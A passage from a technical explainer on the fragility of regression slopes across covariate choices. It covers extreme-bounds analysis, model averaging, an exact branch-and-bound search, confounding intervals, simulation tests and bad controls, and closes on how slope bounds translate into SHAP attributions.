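In the earlier three-correlation example, x had a slope of 0.30 alone and −0.19 with s in the model. With 100 observations and equal prior probabilities, the model with s alone gets 51% of the weight, the model with both variables gets 49%, and the model with x alone gets less than one part in a trillion. The positive slope therefore contributes almost nothing to the average. If x belongs in the model, the probability that its slope is negative is about 98%.

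Averaging weights models by how well they fit, so for a causal claim it is no safer than keeping only the models that fit well. In the breakfast example, it would have given almost no weight to the causally correct model.

Sala-i-Martin and colleagues applied the method to 67 variables and 88 countries, sampling 89 million of the roughly 1.5 × 10^20 possible models. They expected a model to contain seven variables, so each variable started with a probability of 7/67, or about 0.10, of belonging in the regression. The data raised that probability for 18 variables. The highest resulting probabilities were 0.82 for the East Asian indicator, 0.80 for primary schooling and 0.77 for the price of investment goods.

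Even these leading variables would fail an extreme-bounds test. For example, the slope on initial income was significant in only 30% of regressions, yet the probability that the slope was negative, if initial income belonged in the model, was 0.999. The regressions that estimated this slope poorly also fitted the data poorly, so they had little influence on the average.

Averaging can also hide a disagreement about sign. Suppose two models have equal weight, and the slope of x is 0.30 in one and −0.20 in the other, each with a standard error of 0.05. The average slope is 0.05, which is five standard errors from each model's estimate. Both models contain x, so its probability of inclusion is 1. A reader who saw only the average slope and the inclusion probability would conclude that x certainly matters and has a small positive effect.

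An analyst can preserve this information by reporting more than the mean. In this example, the standard deviation across the whole distribution is 0.25, five times the standard error within either model, and the probability of a positive slope is about one half. Sala-i-Martin and colleagues report that probability separately because a variable could have a high probability of inclusion and an uncertain sign. They found that 13 of the 18 leading variables had a sign probability of at least 0.975, and the other five were just below that.

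A slope can have a sign probability of 0.975 even if some models give it the opposite sign, as long as their combined weight is small. The extreme bounds would reveal those models, so they are worth reporting alongside the probability. If a model behind one of the bounds fits badly, the reader can discount it.

The weights also depend on the priors. When Sala-i-Martin and colleagues changed the expected number of variables from 5 to 28, the probability of inclusion for mining's share of GDP rose from 0.07 to 0.76. For the East Asian indicator it fell from 0.89 to 0.46, just above the prior probability of 0.42. They also assumed that each variable belongs in the model independently of the others. Brock and Durlauf object that the theories are connected. Revolutions and political assassinations, for example, may both be rough measures of political instability, which would make each more likely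 to matter if the other does.

Hendry and Krolzig (2004), in *We Ran One Regression*, reject the whole approach. They argue that an analyst needs to run only one regression, with all the candidate variables, and should then simplify it through a disciplined series of tests. Their software did this for a set of growth data within 15 minutes. But the initial regression can be very uninformative. When Sala-i-Martin and colleagues put all 67 variables into one regression for 88 countries, only one was significant at the 10% level. The case for a single regression therefore depends on how reliably the simplification picks the right variables, which Hoover and Perez tested on data where those variables were known.

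### When the straight line is the problem

All these studies varied the list of variables but usually kept the relationships linear. Minier asked whether assuming linearity had caused some of the fragility.

Suppose growth falls as trade rises from low to middling levels, then recovers by the same amount as trade rises further. If countries are spread evenly over the range, the best-fitting straight line has a slope close to zero, and small changes in the covariates can make it positive or negative. A model with a squared term would show a steep fall followed by a steep rise.

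Minier repeated Levine and Renelt's procedure on their data with three changes, one at a time:

- **Squared terms:** total government expenditure, income taxes and trade volume became robust. Trade had a negative association with growth at low volumes and a positive one at high volumes.
- **Interactions with initial income:** total expenditure, education spending, total taxes and income taxes became robust. Their negative association with growth was weaker in richer countries.
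- **Separate income groups:** among the poorest 75% of countries, five variables became robust, four of them fiscal. One was the government's budget surplus, which had a positive association with growth.

Levine and Renelt had found no robust fiscal variable. *A non-linear sensitivity analysis of cross-country growth regressions* (2000) made their regression more flexible and found that inflation, exchange-rate distortions and unstable domestic credit then had robust negative effects on growth.

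Minier's results call for caution for two reasons. First, when a model includes a squared term or an interaction, the slope in the bounds describes the effect only where the squared or interacted variable is zero, not the effect for every country. Second, Minier searched over specifications, trying several forms and reporting the variables that passed under each, with income cut-offs chosen arbitrarily at the 25th and 75th percentiles. A sceptic who kept the linear models in the model space would still call the variables fragile.

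The point about linearity still matters for machine learning because decision trees and neural networks can fit curves and interactions without an analyst specifying them. They need not have the fragility that comes from fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. The high failure rate in growth regressions is therefore a poor guide to how often feature attributions would fail a similar check.

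The choice of countries also affects which variables are significant. Sturm and de Haan (2005), in *Determinants of Long-term Growth*, re-analysed Sala-i-Martin's data using a method that fits the bulk of the observations and flags those far from the fitted line. In the basic model, it flagged Botswana, Guyana, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea. They then added the other 59 variables one at a time, dropping between 1 and 15 outlying countries each time. Growth in the terms of trade (export prices relative to import prices) went from clearly insignificant to highly significant, several other variables did much the same, and none moved in the opposite direction.

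Sturm and de Haan combined this method with Sala-i-Martin's test and singled out five variables: years open to trade, equipment investment, the fraction of Muslims, and the indicators for Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa. The Confucian share, the only variable to pass the original extreme test, is not among them, probably because three of the five countries flagged in the basic model are East Asian economies. A slope can thus be robust to every choice of covariates in the pool and still depend on a few observations.

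### Vibration of effects in health data

The growth studies had few countries and many overlapping variables, which makes fragility likely, but health surveys have far more observations. In *Assessment of Vibration of Effects due to Model Specification*, Patel, Burford and Ioannidis (2015) used a large US health survey to study how 417 clinical, environmental and physiological variables were associated with the risk of death. They chose 13 covariates and, for each variable, fitted a model with each of the 2^13 = 8,192 possible combinations. They call the resulting spread of estimates the vibration of effects.

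The health study compared the 1st and 99th percentiles of the estimates instead of the extremes, so the 80 or so most extreme models at each end could not affect the result. For 31% of the variables, the two percentiles still pointed in opposite directions. One form of vitamin E, for example, was associated with a higher risk of death in some models and a lower risk in others. The other 69% kept the same direction between those percentiles, which shows that a variable can keep its sign across thousands of models. This test is more lenient than the one that 58 of Sala-i-Martin's 59 variables failed, and it ignores statistical significance, so the two failure rates are not directly comparable.

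Bruns and Ioannidis (2019) recommend the same general approach for econometrics, with conclusions based on a large set of models rather than a small, selective one. Software has made this easy. *ExtremeBounds* (Hlavac, 2016) describes an R package that calculates both Leamer's and Sala-i-Martin's versions of extreme-bounds analysis, and lists applications ranging from democratization to Olympic medal counts.

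A computer can fit every subset of 13 covariates, but 67 covariates have too many subsets, so the analyst has to sample. Hlavac warns that a random sample of models gives unbiased estimates for Sala-i-Martin's version but tends to miss the most extreme models, which makes Leamer's bounds too narrow and can make a fragile slope look robust.

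## Searching every subset of covariates exactly

A random sample of models can prove that a slope is fragile, but not that it is robust. If only one of the 1,073,741,824 models for 30 covariates reverses the sign, a random sample of a million models has about a 0.1% chance of containing it. A sample of 8,192, the number of models per variable in the vibration-of-effects study, has a 1 in 131,072 chance. As Knaeble and colleagues point out, calculating a standard error across the sampled slopes would not solve this. The standard error describes how much slopes typically vary, whereas the bounds depend on the most extreme slopes.

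A 2024 algorithm finds the exact smallest and largest slope over every subset of the covariates, often after fitting only a tiny fraction of the possible models. It uses branch and bound, a standard optimisation technique. It splits the models into groups, works out how extreme the slopes in each group could be, and discards any group that cannot contain a new extreme.

### Included and candidate covariates

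Two lists of covariates define each group of models, or node. Every model in the group includes all the covariates on the first list and may include any of those on the second, called candidates. Covariates on neither list are excluded from every model in the group. The search starts with an empty first list and all p covariates as candidates, so the first node contains all 2^p models.

At each node, the algorithm first fits the model with x and the included covariates but no candidates. If the slope of x is a new minimum or maximum, the algorithm records it. The algorithm then regresses x, y and each candidate on the included covariates and keeps only the residuals. As in the example with SAT scores, working with residuals leaves the slope of x unchanged, so the algorithm can leave the included covariates out of the rest of the calculation.

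### One interval for all the models in a group

Suppose x and y are standardised and the analyst adds some set of candidates to the model. Knaeble, Osting and Abramson (2019), in *Regression Analysis of Unmeasured Confounding*, write the new slope as

slope of x = (corr(x,y) − R_x · R_y · r) / (1 − R_x²)

- R_x² is the share of the variation in x that the added covariates predict.
- R_y² is the share of the variation in y that they predict.
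- r is the correlation between their predictions of x and their predictions of y.

Multiplying the result by the standard deviation of y divided by that of x gives the slope for unstandardised variables. With a single covariate, r is either 1 or −1, and the formula is the one in the three-correlation example, where R_x · R_y · r was 0.6 × 0.7.

The algorithm can bound this slope without knowing which candidates the analyst adds. R-squared never falls when a variable enters a regression, so R_x² and R_y² cannot exceed their values with all the candidates included. Two regressions give these upper limits. The correlation r must lie between −1 and 1, and so must the correlation between the parts of x and y that the covariates leave unexplained.

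Knaeble, Osting and Abramson proved that the smallest and largest slopes within these limits occur among at most 88 points, each of which has an explicit formula. They call the range between these two slopes the confounding interval. It may be wider than necessary, because it allows combinations of R_x², R_y² and r that no subset of the candidates produces. But it never excludes a slope that a subset within the limits does produce, so the algorithm can safely use it to discard models.

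The algorithm discards a node if its interval lies within the range of slopes already found. Otherwise, it picks one candidate and creates two nodes, one that includes the candidate and one that leaves it out. It picks the candidate whose correlations with x and y have the largest product in absolute value, since that candidate is likely to move the slope most. The remaining candidates then tend to be weak, so later nodes have narrow intervals and are easier to discard.

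### A search by hand

In the three-correlation example, x and y have a correlation of 0.3, and s has correlations of 0.6 with x and 0.7 with y. We now add two weaker covariates: t, which has correlations of 0.1 with x and 0.2 with y, and u, which has a correlation of 0.1 with both x and y. We assume that s, t and u are uncorrelated with one another to keep the arithmetic short.

| Node | Included | Candidates | Slope of x | Interval for the group | Range found so far | Action |
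|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | s, t, u | 0.300 | −0.247 to 1.047 | 0.300 only | split on s |
| 2 | none | t, u | 0.300 | 0.274 to 0.338 | 0.300 only | split on t |
| 3 | s | t, u | −0.188 | −0.245 to −0.143 | −0.188 to 0.300 | split on t |
| 4 | none | u | 0.300 | 0.293 to 0.313 | −0.188 to 0.300 | split on u |
| 5 | t | u | 0.283 | 0.276 to 0.296 | −0.188 to 0.300 | discard |
| 6 | s | u | −0.188 | −0.206 to −0.175 | −0.188 to 0.300 | split on u |
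| 7 | s, t | u | −0.222 | −0.242 to −0.210 | −0.222 to 0.300 | split on u |

At node 1, the three covariates together predict 38% of the variation in x and 54% of the variation in y. Setting r to 1 gives the lower end of the interval, (0.3 − √(0.38 × 0.54)) / 0.62 = −0.247. Setting r to −1 would give 1.21, but no data could produce that slope, because the unexplained parts of x and y would need a correlation of 1.41. The largest possible slope is 1.047.

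At node 5, every slope in the group must be between 0.276 and 0.296. The algorithm has already found slopes of −0.188 and 0.300, so it discards the group without fitting the model with t and u. The search ends after six more nodes, which have no candidates left. The last of them includes all three covariates and has a slope of −0.242, so the exact range is −0.242 to 0.300.

This took 13 nodes, although there are only eight models, so fitting them all would have been quicker. The method saves time when it can discard nodes early. With 30 covariates, discarding a node that has 25 candidates left rules out 33,554,432 models at once.

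Leamer's bounds could replace the confounding interval here. They cover every linear combination of the candidates, so they contain the slope from every subset. They also never extend beyond the confounding interval, because every such combination satisfies the same R-squared ceilings. At node 1 they run from −0.244 to 0.302, very close to the exact answer, and at node 4 they would have let the algorithm discard the group. An analyst who only wants to know whether the sign can change should therefore calculate Leamer's bounds first. If they exclude zero, no subset can reverse the sign and the search is unnecessary.

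### How much faster it is

Knaeble and colleagues compared their algorithm with brute force, which fits every model, on four data sets. They ran both on a 2017 laptop.

| Focus variable and outcome | Rows | Covariates | Models | Nodes searched | Brute force | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calories and body mass index | 14,208 | 10 | 1,024 | 1,323 | 11.3 s | 37.8 s |
| Share of population over 65 and health spending, by country | 215 | 21 | 2,097,152 | 30,537 | 50.5 min | 5.0 min |
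| Vitamin D and body mass index | 4,269 | 27 | 134,217,728 | 78,561 | over 180 min | 62.8 min |
| White blood count and length of hospital stay | 9,105 | 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 41,537 | over 180 min | 42.4 min |

With 10 covariates, branch and bound took more than three times as long as brute force. Pruning removed about a third of the 2,047 nodes in the full search tree, too few to make up for each node taking about 2.6 times as long as fitting one model.

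With 30 covariates, the algorithm visited about one node for every 26,000 models. Brute force would have taken about 18 days, even at the speed of the 21-covariate trial, which had far fewer rows. The search with 30 covariates visited fewer nodes than the one with 27, so the running time depends on the data as well as on the number of covariates. The algorithm may be unable to discard any nodes, and in that worst case it visits nearly twice as many nodes as there are models.

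### Vitamin D and body mass

The vitamin D trial used data from a US health survey. With no covariates, each extra nmol/L of vitamin D in the blood was associated with a body mass index 0.0496 kg/m² lower. Knaeble and colleagues thought adjusting for covariates could plausibly reverse this association. For example, people who exercise outdoors may have both more vitamin D and a lower body mass index.

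They started with seven covariates: fish consumption, vitamin D supplements, physical activity, age, gender and two indicators of race. They then added 20 interaction terms, each the product of two of these covariates. Over all 2^27 subsets, the slope stayed between −0.0581 and −0.0440.

The slope is robust over these subsets in Leamer's sense. For attribution methods that reduce to the slope times the distance from the average, the bounds on the slope also bound the attribution. Someone with 20 nmol/L more vitamin D than average would get an attribution between −1.16 and −0.88 from any of the 134 million models.

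Unlike Leamer's bounds, the result still depends on how the analyst codes the covariates. Some subsets contain an interaction, such as age times gender, without containing age or gender on its own. Measuring age from 40 instead of from birth would change those models and could change the bounds.

### What the search leaves out

The published algorithm treats a model that explains 1% of the variation in y the same as one that explains 60%. It also ignores outliers and sampling error, and Knaeble and colleagues intend it for census data or large representative samples. It would therefore be poorly suited to growth regressions on 88 countries, where sampling error accounts for much of the uncertainty.

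The method requires models that are linear in their parameters and fitted by least squares, so it does not apply directly to logistic regression, the usual choice for yes/no outcomes. The models can include squared terms and interactions between covariates. They can also include interactions with x, but then the slope of x no longer describes its whole effect.

A fit restriction would be fairly easy to add. The algorithm would record a slope only if the model's R-squared was above a chosen floor. It could also discard a whole node if the model with all the node's candidates fell below the floor, since no smaller model in that node could fit better.

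### Capping the number of covariates

Analysts often limit the number of covariates in each model, as Levine and Renelt did when they added at most three at a time. With 30 covariates and a cap of five, there are 174,437 models, which a laptop could fit in about half an hour at the brute-force speed of the 10-covariate trial. With more covariates, brute force can be impractical even with a cap. For 100 covariates, a cap of five leaves about 79 million models and a cap of ten leaves about 19 trillion.

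A cap on the number of covariates can only narrow the range of slopes, and it can hide a change of sign. Suppose x and y have a correlation of 0.3, and two uncorrelated covariates each correlate 0.4 with x and 0.5 with y. The slope of x is 0.30 alone, 0.12 with either covariate and −0.15 with both. The slope looks robust under a cap of one covariate, so anyone who reports capped bounds should also report the cap.

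The algorithm could cap the number of covariates at k. The confounding interval would remain valid but would often be too wide, since it allows for adding all the candidates even when only a few more can be included. A tighter interval would require knowing how well the best small set of candidates can predict x and y, which is itself a difficult search.

### Adding a fit constraint as well

Finding the k variables that best predict an outcome is called best-subset regression. Bertsimas, King and Mazumder (2015), in *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens*, solved it with mixed-integer optimisation, which handles problems that combine continuous quantities with yes/no choices. Each variable has a switch set to 0 or 1. If a variable's switch is 0, its slope must be zero. At most k switches can be 1.

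The standard software could handle only about 30 variables. The new method found provably optimal models with hundreds of variables in minutes. Proving that a model was the best took much longer than finding it. On diabetes data with 64 variables, the solver found the best model within seconds but needed 10 to 20 minutes to prove it was optimal.

To speed up the main search, Bertsimas and colleagues also calculated the smallest and largest values each slope could take without the squared error exceeding a limit. They left the cap out of this step. Adding it back would give a range subject to both the cap and the error limit, but that range would mean something different from the one Knaeble and colleagues calculate.

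Coker, Rudin and King (2018), in *A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results*, distinguish two kinds of range. In one, the analyst may change the specification but must then fit the model properly. In the other, any model counts if its error is low enough, even if no fitting procedure would have chosen its slopes. In the three-correlation example, the only least-squares model that contains x and reaches 95% of the maximum R-squared gives x a slope of −0.19. If the slopes can take any values that keep R-squared above that level, the slope of x can be anywhere from −0.39 to 0.01.

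A mixed-integer solver could search only models properly fitted by least squares. In these models, the residuals are uncorrelated with every included variable. This condition is linear in the slopes, and the switches can apply it to just the included variables. When the variables are standardised, the R-squared of a least-squares model is also linear in the slopes, because it equals the sum of each slope times its variable's correlation with y. The solver could therefore find the minimum and maximum slope of x under both the cap and the fit floor.

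It is less clear whether this would be fast enough. Cory-Wright and Gómez (2023) considered adding a cap to similar bounds on a model's prediction error in *Stability-Adjusted Cross-Validation for Sparse Linear Regression*, but warned that it might not be practical. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) is a more encouraging precedent. It uses mathematical optimisation to find the range of fairness measures over near-optimal linear models, with limits on sparsity.

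Another option is to list every small model that fits well. Liu and Lodi (2026), in *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches*, describe a branch-and-bound method that processes many nodes at once on a graphics processor. This made it up to 10 to 100 times faster than processing one node at a time. The method can collect every set of at most k variables whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of the best. An analyst could then refit each model and find the smallest and largest slope. Unlike the algorithm of Knaeble and colleagues, the method also covers logistic regression.

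### When the range contains the causal effect

The range over all subsets contains the causal effect if at least one subset of the measured covariates is admissible. Economists call this partial identification because the data and that assumption narrow the effect to an interval rather than a single value.

Measuring more covariates makes the assumption more plausible but can widen the interval. Including a covariate that nobody should adjust for, such as blood glucose in the breakfast example, may also widen the interval, but the interval remains valid because the search still includes the subsets without that covariate.

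Caps on the number of covariates and floors on fit are riskier because they can exclude the only admissible subset, and the causal effect may then lie outside the resulting range. A cap of five excludes that subset if it has six covariates. A fit floor excludes it if the admissible model predicts poorly, as it did in the breakfast example.

Knaeble and colleagues point out that the assumption fails in the vitamin D example if genes affect both vitamin D and body mass and the measured covariates do not account for them. The range of −0.0581 to −0.0440 would still be correct for the measured covariates, but the causal effect could lie outside it.

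### Covariates that nobody measured

The confounding interval was originally designed for unmeasured covariates. Knaeble, Osting and Abramson illustrated it with a study of 248 children that linked prenatal exposure to flame retardants with lower IQ at age seven. The slope was −4.48 IQ points per unit of log exposure. They supposed that the mother's diet predicted 10% to 50% of the variation in exposure and up to 20% of the variation in IQ. Adjusting for diet could then give any slope from −36.60 to 17.71. If r could not be negative, the interval would shrink to −36.60 to −5.25, so the adjusted slope would be negative.

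Knaeble and Hughes (2025), in *Multiple Regression Analysis of Unmeasured Confounding*, extend this to regressions that already contain measured covariates. They assume that the measured covariates, together with some unmeasured ones, form an admissible set. The analyst sets a ceiling on how much of the variation in x all these covariates could predict, and another for y. To find how much the unmeasured covariates could add, the method converts each ceiling:

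share of the remaining variation = (ceiling − R² of the measured covariates) / (1 − R² of the measured covariates)

It then calculates the confounding interval from the residuals, using these shares as the limits on R_x² and R_y².

One example uses 298,334 births to mothers who smoked up to 20 cigarettes a day. After adjustment for the parents' ages and other covariates, each extra daily cigarette was associated with a birth weight 6.09 grams lower, with a standard error of 0.17. The measured covariates predicted 5% of the variation in smoking and 3% in birth weight. With both ceilings at 40%, the interval runs from −64.05 to 44.86 grams, so under ceilings this loose the regression cannot establish whether smoking raises or lowers birth weight.

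The other example uses only 77 observations of winter wind and air pollution in Salt Lake City. The slope of log pollution on wind speed was −0.78 per knot after adjustment for air pressure. With ceilings of 60% for wind and 45% for pollution, the interval is −2.93 to −0.44, which is entirely negative. Lower ceilings of 25% and 40% narrow it to −1.17 to −0.62. Knaeble and Hughes argue that low ceilings are reasonable here because weather is partly random, so even unmeasured covariates could not predict it well. The data cannot confirm the ceilings, and a causal reading also assumes that wind has the same effect throughout.

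Knaeble and colleagues suspect that combining the two methods, by searching every subset of the measured covariates and allowing for unmeasured ones at each step, would add nothing. The model with no measured covariates leaves the most room for unmeasured ones, so it would probably produce the widest interval by itself.

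## Tests where the true model is known

An exact search can establish that a slope keeps its sign in every model, but not that the slope is correct. The correct slope is rarely known for real data, so the bounds are tested on data generated from a known equation, which statisticians call the data-generating process or the true model.

Ericsson uses cases like this to argue that robustness in Leamer's sense is a poor guide to the truth. The argument's four propositions are that a slope may be robust (the first) or fragile (the third) when the model space includes the true model, and robust (the second) or fragile (the fourth) when it does not.

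All four cases occur in British data on the demand for money from 1964 to 1989. Ericsson takes an equation for the growth of money holdings that had passed many statistical tests, treats it as the true model, and calculates the bounds for two of its slopes.

| Focus variable | Bounds with the "true" model in the space | Bounds without it |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | −0.79 to −0.63 (robust) | −0.79 to −0.72 (robust) |
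| Last quarter's growth of money relative to spending | −0.18 to 0.34 (fragile) | −0.13 to 0.34 (fragile) |

Ericsson concludes that a robust slope gives no information about whether any of the models is true. That conclusion is stronger than the propositions support, since they show only that each combination can happen. A medical test can give both false positives and false negatives and still be useful if both are rare. Estimating how often extreme bounds mislead requires simulations.

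### A correct slope that fails the test

In Ericsson's third example, the true model is

y = 1·x − 3·s + error

where x, s and the error all have a variance of one, and x and s have a correlation of 0.5. The focus variable is x, and s is doubtful. There are only two models to fit, one with s and one without.

With s in the model, the expected slope of x is 1, the true value. Without s, the slope of x also includes part of the effect of s and becomes 1 + 0.5 × (−3) = −0.5. The extreme bounds are therefore −0.5 and 1.0, and the slope is fragile.

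Yet the full model estimates the slope precisely. With 100 observations, its standard error is √(1/(100 × 0.75)) ≈ 0.12, which gives a t-value above eight. Leamer's theorem on sign changes doesn't rule out a sign change here, because the t-value of s is about −26, which is larger in magnitude.

The example is a serious problem for the original method, but less so for the versions that require a minimum fit. The full model explains about 88% of the variation in y and the short one about 3%, so any minimum above 4% of the full model's R-squared would exclude the negative slope.

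### A stable slope that is wrong

A fit floor does not help if s was never measured. Suppose the true model is the same, but the analyst has only x and another variable z, which has no effect on y and no correlation with x or s. The slope of x is about −0.5 whether or not the model includes z. The bounds nearly coincide, so with enough data the analyst would report a robust negative slope when the true slope is +1.

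This is a version of Ericsson's second example, in which an important variable is missing from every model. More observations make the problem worse because the bounds narrow around the wrong value. With 1,000 observations, the t-value would be about −5.7.

A slope can also be stable and wrong by chance. The research-methods blog Data Colada used a US survey to test a deliberately silly hypothesis, that people with odd ID numbers are more likely to read horoscopes. People with odd numbers were about 11 percentage points more likely to read them (p < 0.01), and the estimate hardly moved as more covariates entered the model. Because the ID numbers were assigned at random, they had almost no correlation with any covariate, so adding covariates could not change the slope much, even if the slope was a fluke.

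Lu and White (2014), in *Robustness checks and robustness tests in applied economics*, conclude that robustness checks, as researchers commonly run them, provide neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that a slope is structurally valid, meaning that it measures a real effect. Prallon (2026), in *How Robust are Robustness Checks?*, found explicit robustness checks in 52 of the 56 papers that one applied economics journal published in 2023. Prallon also stresses that these checks are a limited measure of bias from anything outside the specifications a researcher can observe.

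### The encompassing reply

Ericsson objects that extreme-bounds analysis treats every change in a slope as a concern, whatever its cause. The alternative is a principle called encompassing. One model encompasses another if it can account for the other's results. When s is the only doubtful variable, this uses the same formula as Leamer's farm example. The slope of x when the model omits s equals its slope when the model includes s, plus the slope of s times the change in s per unit of x.

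In the third example, the full model therefore predicts that dropping s will give x a slope of −0.5. The short regression gives that slope, so it is no evidence against the full model. Ericsson would worry about a change in slope only if the fuller model could not explain it.

In the full money equation, the slope on last quarter's money growth is −0.18. It becomes +0.34 if the analyst drops inflation and the interest rate, but R-squared then falls from 0.76 to 0.13, and an F-test overwhelmingly rejects the shorter model. Ericsson considers the positive slope an expected result of leaving out the interest rate. If the F-test had accepted the shorter model, wide bounds would have reflected imprecise estimates instead.

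However, the accounting formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds exactly for any least-squares regression and any shorter version of it. Even a badly wrong full model "predicts" the slopes of its own sub-models perfectly. The F-test separates the two models, but it measures only whether the dropped variables help to predict y.

Encompassing is a stricter test when neither model contains the other, because a model must then account for results that involve variables it lacks. Ericsson also asks whether slopes stay constant in other periods and under other policies. The money equation remained stable while the behaviour of inflation and interest rates changed, which is better evidence for it than its ability to reproduce the slopes of its sub-models.

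Prallon builds a similar asymmetry into a statistic. The researcher defends one main specification as causal and expects the others to be somewhat biased. The "robustness radius" is the smallest distance b for which the data do not reject the hypothesis that every other slope lies within b of the main one. In Ericsson's third example, the radius would be somewhat below 1.5, the gap between the two estimated slopes, because it allows for sampling error. The radius measures how far the slopes differ, and the researcher has to judge whether that difference matters.

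Another compromise is to calculate the bounds only from models that pass a set of statistical tests. Edwards, Sams and Yang (2006), in *A Refinement in the Specification of Empirical Macroeconomic Models*, searched for such models in Levine and Renelt's growth study and found that these models gave rather different results from the original.

### Simulated growth data

Hoover and Perez (2004), in *Truth and Robustness in Cross-country Growth Regressions*, used artificial growth data to test how often three of these methods get the answer right. Hoover (2012), in *The Role of Hypothesis Testing in the Molding of Econometric Models*, describes the design and results.

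Hoover and Perez combined real explanatory variables with artificial growth rates. They took 36 variables for 107 countries from Levine and Renelt's data, picked some at random to be the true determinants, and regressed actual growth on them to get realistic slopes. They then generated growth rates from those slopes, adding random errors based on the regression's residuals. They did this for 0, 3, 7 and 14 true determinants, with 30 selections for each number and 100 simulated data sets for each selection, or 12,000 data sets in all.

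The first method was Levine and Renelt's version of extreme bounds, which rejects a variable if its slope is insignificant in even one regression. Here it required 6,545 regressions per variable, one for each possible set of three other variables. The second method, a modified test based on Sala-i-Martin's work, rejects a variable only if its slope is insignificant in more than 5% of the regressions. This rule is simpler than the weighted distribution in Sala-i-Martin's own study.

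The third was general-to-specific search, which Hendry and Krolzig favour. It starts with all 36 variables and repeatedly drops the one with the lowest t-value, checking after each step that the smaller model still passes a set of tests. If the model fails, the variable goes back in and the search tries dropping the variable with the next-lowest t-value. The search follows several paths in two overlapping parts of the data and keeps only the variables that remain in both.

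The table gives two numbers for each method. False acceptance is the share of irrelevant variables that the method accepted. Detection is how often it found the true determinants, relative to a regression that contained exactly the right variables. Even that regression misses some determinants because of noise.

| True determinants | Extreme bounds: false acceptance | Extreme bounds: detection | Modified test: false acceptance | Modified test: detection | General-to-specific: false acceptance | General-to-specific: detection |
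|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | – | 5.5% | – | 3.8% | – |
| 3 | 0.02% | 43% | 25.9% | 77% | 3.9% | 95% |
| 7 | 0.15% | 13% | 29.5% | 110% | 4.1% | 93% |
| 14 | 0.1% | 4% | 27.3% | 67% | 5.1% | 82% |

Extreme-bounds analysis almost never accepted an irrelevant variable, but it rejected most of the true determinants. It rejected an average of at least 57% of them when there were three, 87% when there were seven and 96% when there were fourteen. General-to-specific search rejected at least 5%, 7% and 18%, respectively. These minimums assume that the comparison regression found every determinant.

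The modified test had the opposite problem of accepting too many irrelevant variables. With seven true determinants, 29 variables are irrelevant, and the modified test accepted eight or nine of them in a typical data set, while general-to-specific search accepted about one.

Both failures probably occurred because the regressions were small. Each contained only four variables, so when there were 14 true determinants, it left out at least ten. An irrelevant variable that is correlated with an omitted determinant can look important in nearly every regression, and a real determinant has to stay significant in thousands of misspecified models to pass the extreme test. When there were no true determinants to omit, the modified test's false acceptance rate was close to the intended 5%.

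General-to-specific search succeeds even though economists have good reason to distrust searching. Hoover cites a 1983 calculation by Lovell for data in which no variable has any effect. An analyst who tries pairs of variables until one is significant at the 5% level has a 40% chance of finding one with 20 candidate variables and a 92% chance with 100. Hoover attributes the better results of general-to-specific search to the many tests a model must pass at each step.

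The design favoured that method, though. The true model was always linear and a subset of the 36 variables, so the starting regression's only fault was that it included irrelevant variables. There were also about three countries per variable. A search that starts from 67 variables and 88 countries, as in Sala-i-Martin and colleagues' data, would have far fewer countries per variable.

Later simulations showed the same lopsided pattern in extreme bounds. According to Plümper and Traunmüller (2018), in *The sensitivity of sensitivity analysis*, a variable that passes Leamer's test is almost certain to belong in the model, but researchers should not infer anything from a failure. Passing is strong evidence only if the important variables are among the candidates. Hoover and Perez's candidates included every true determinant, but in the example of the robust slope with the wrong sign, nobody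 had measured s.

### Bad controls

Hoover and Perez calculated growth from the explanatory variables, so none of those variables could be an effect of growth. Real data sets often include covariates that are effects of the outcome, or of both the outcome and the focus variable. Economists call these bad controls, and blood glucose was one in the breakfast example.

Suppose scholarship applicants get separate marks for an exam, an interview and an essay. The marks are unrelated, each has an average of zero and a variance of one, and the total is their sum. Regressing the interview mark on the exam mark correctly gives a slope of zero.

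Now add the total as a covariate. Subtracting the exam mark from the total leaves interview plus essay, and on average half of that is the interview mark. The best prediction is therefore

interview = 0.5 × total − 0.5 × exam

The exam mark now has a slope of −0.5, although it has no effect on the interview. Among applicants with the same total, those who did better in the exam must have done worse on the other two marks combined. With 100 applicants, the t-value of this spurious slope would be about −5.8.

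A bad control can also make a real effect look fragile. If each extra point in the exam raised the interview mark by 0.3, with the variances unchanged, the slope would be 0.30 without the total as a control and −0.32 with it. Chen and Pearl (2015) warn in *Exogeneity and Robustness* that robustness tests raise false alarms in this way, because adding some variables shifts a slope that was already valid.

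No careful analyst would control for the total when estimating the effect of the exam, but a search over every subset of controls includes the total in half of its models. If three of the candidates are bad controls, seven in eight models contain at least one. Neither a fit floor nor general-to-specific search would remove the bad controls. In the example with unrelated marks, adding the total raises R-squared from 0 to 0.5, and the total's t-value is about 10, so both methods would favour the wrong model.

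The analyst must therefore exclude bad controls before the search, using knowledge of how the variables came about. This is easy for a total score but often disputed in social science. Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025), in *Estimating the extent and sources of model uncertainty in political science*, combined extreme-bounds analysis with variation in several other modelling choices. The sociologist Katrin Auspurg objected that many of their models were unjustified. According to Quantitative Social Research's *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025), including such models can "vastly overstate uncertainty".

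Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025), in *Reply to Auspurg*, accept that controlling for common effects can cause problems, but answer that researchers often disagree about which controls to exclude. They add that, even in Auspurg's restricted set, more than 65% of the slopes linking union density to social spending were statistically insignificant. That is a fair objection to calling the association robust, but an insignificant slope may only be imprecisely estimated, so it does not show that justified models disagree about the sign.

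In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman attribute the problem to models that estimate different quantities. There is no reason to expect estimates from such models to agree, and their spread mixes uncertainty about the value of a quantity with uncertainty about which quantity to estimate. If researchers disagree about whether a covariate is a bad control, they can calculate one set of bounds with it among the candidates and another without it, much as Leamer did for the five imaginary researchers.

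## Ranges of importance across equally good prediction models

In a linear model, bounds on a slope convert exactly into bounds on a SHAP value. To explain a prediction for one person, SHAP starts from a case in some background data and switches its features, one at a time, to that person's values. A feature's SHAP value is the average change in the output when it switches, over every order of switching and every background case. In a linear model, switching feature j changes the output by its slope w_j times the change in the feature, whatever the other features are. The average is therefore

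SHAP value of feature j = w_j × (x_j − mean of feature j)

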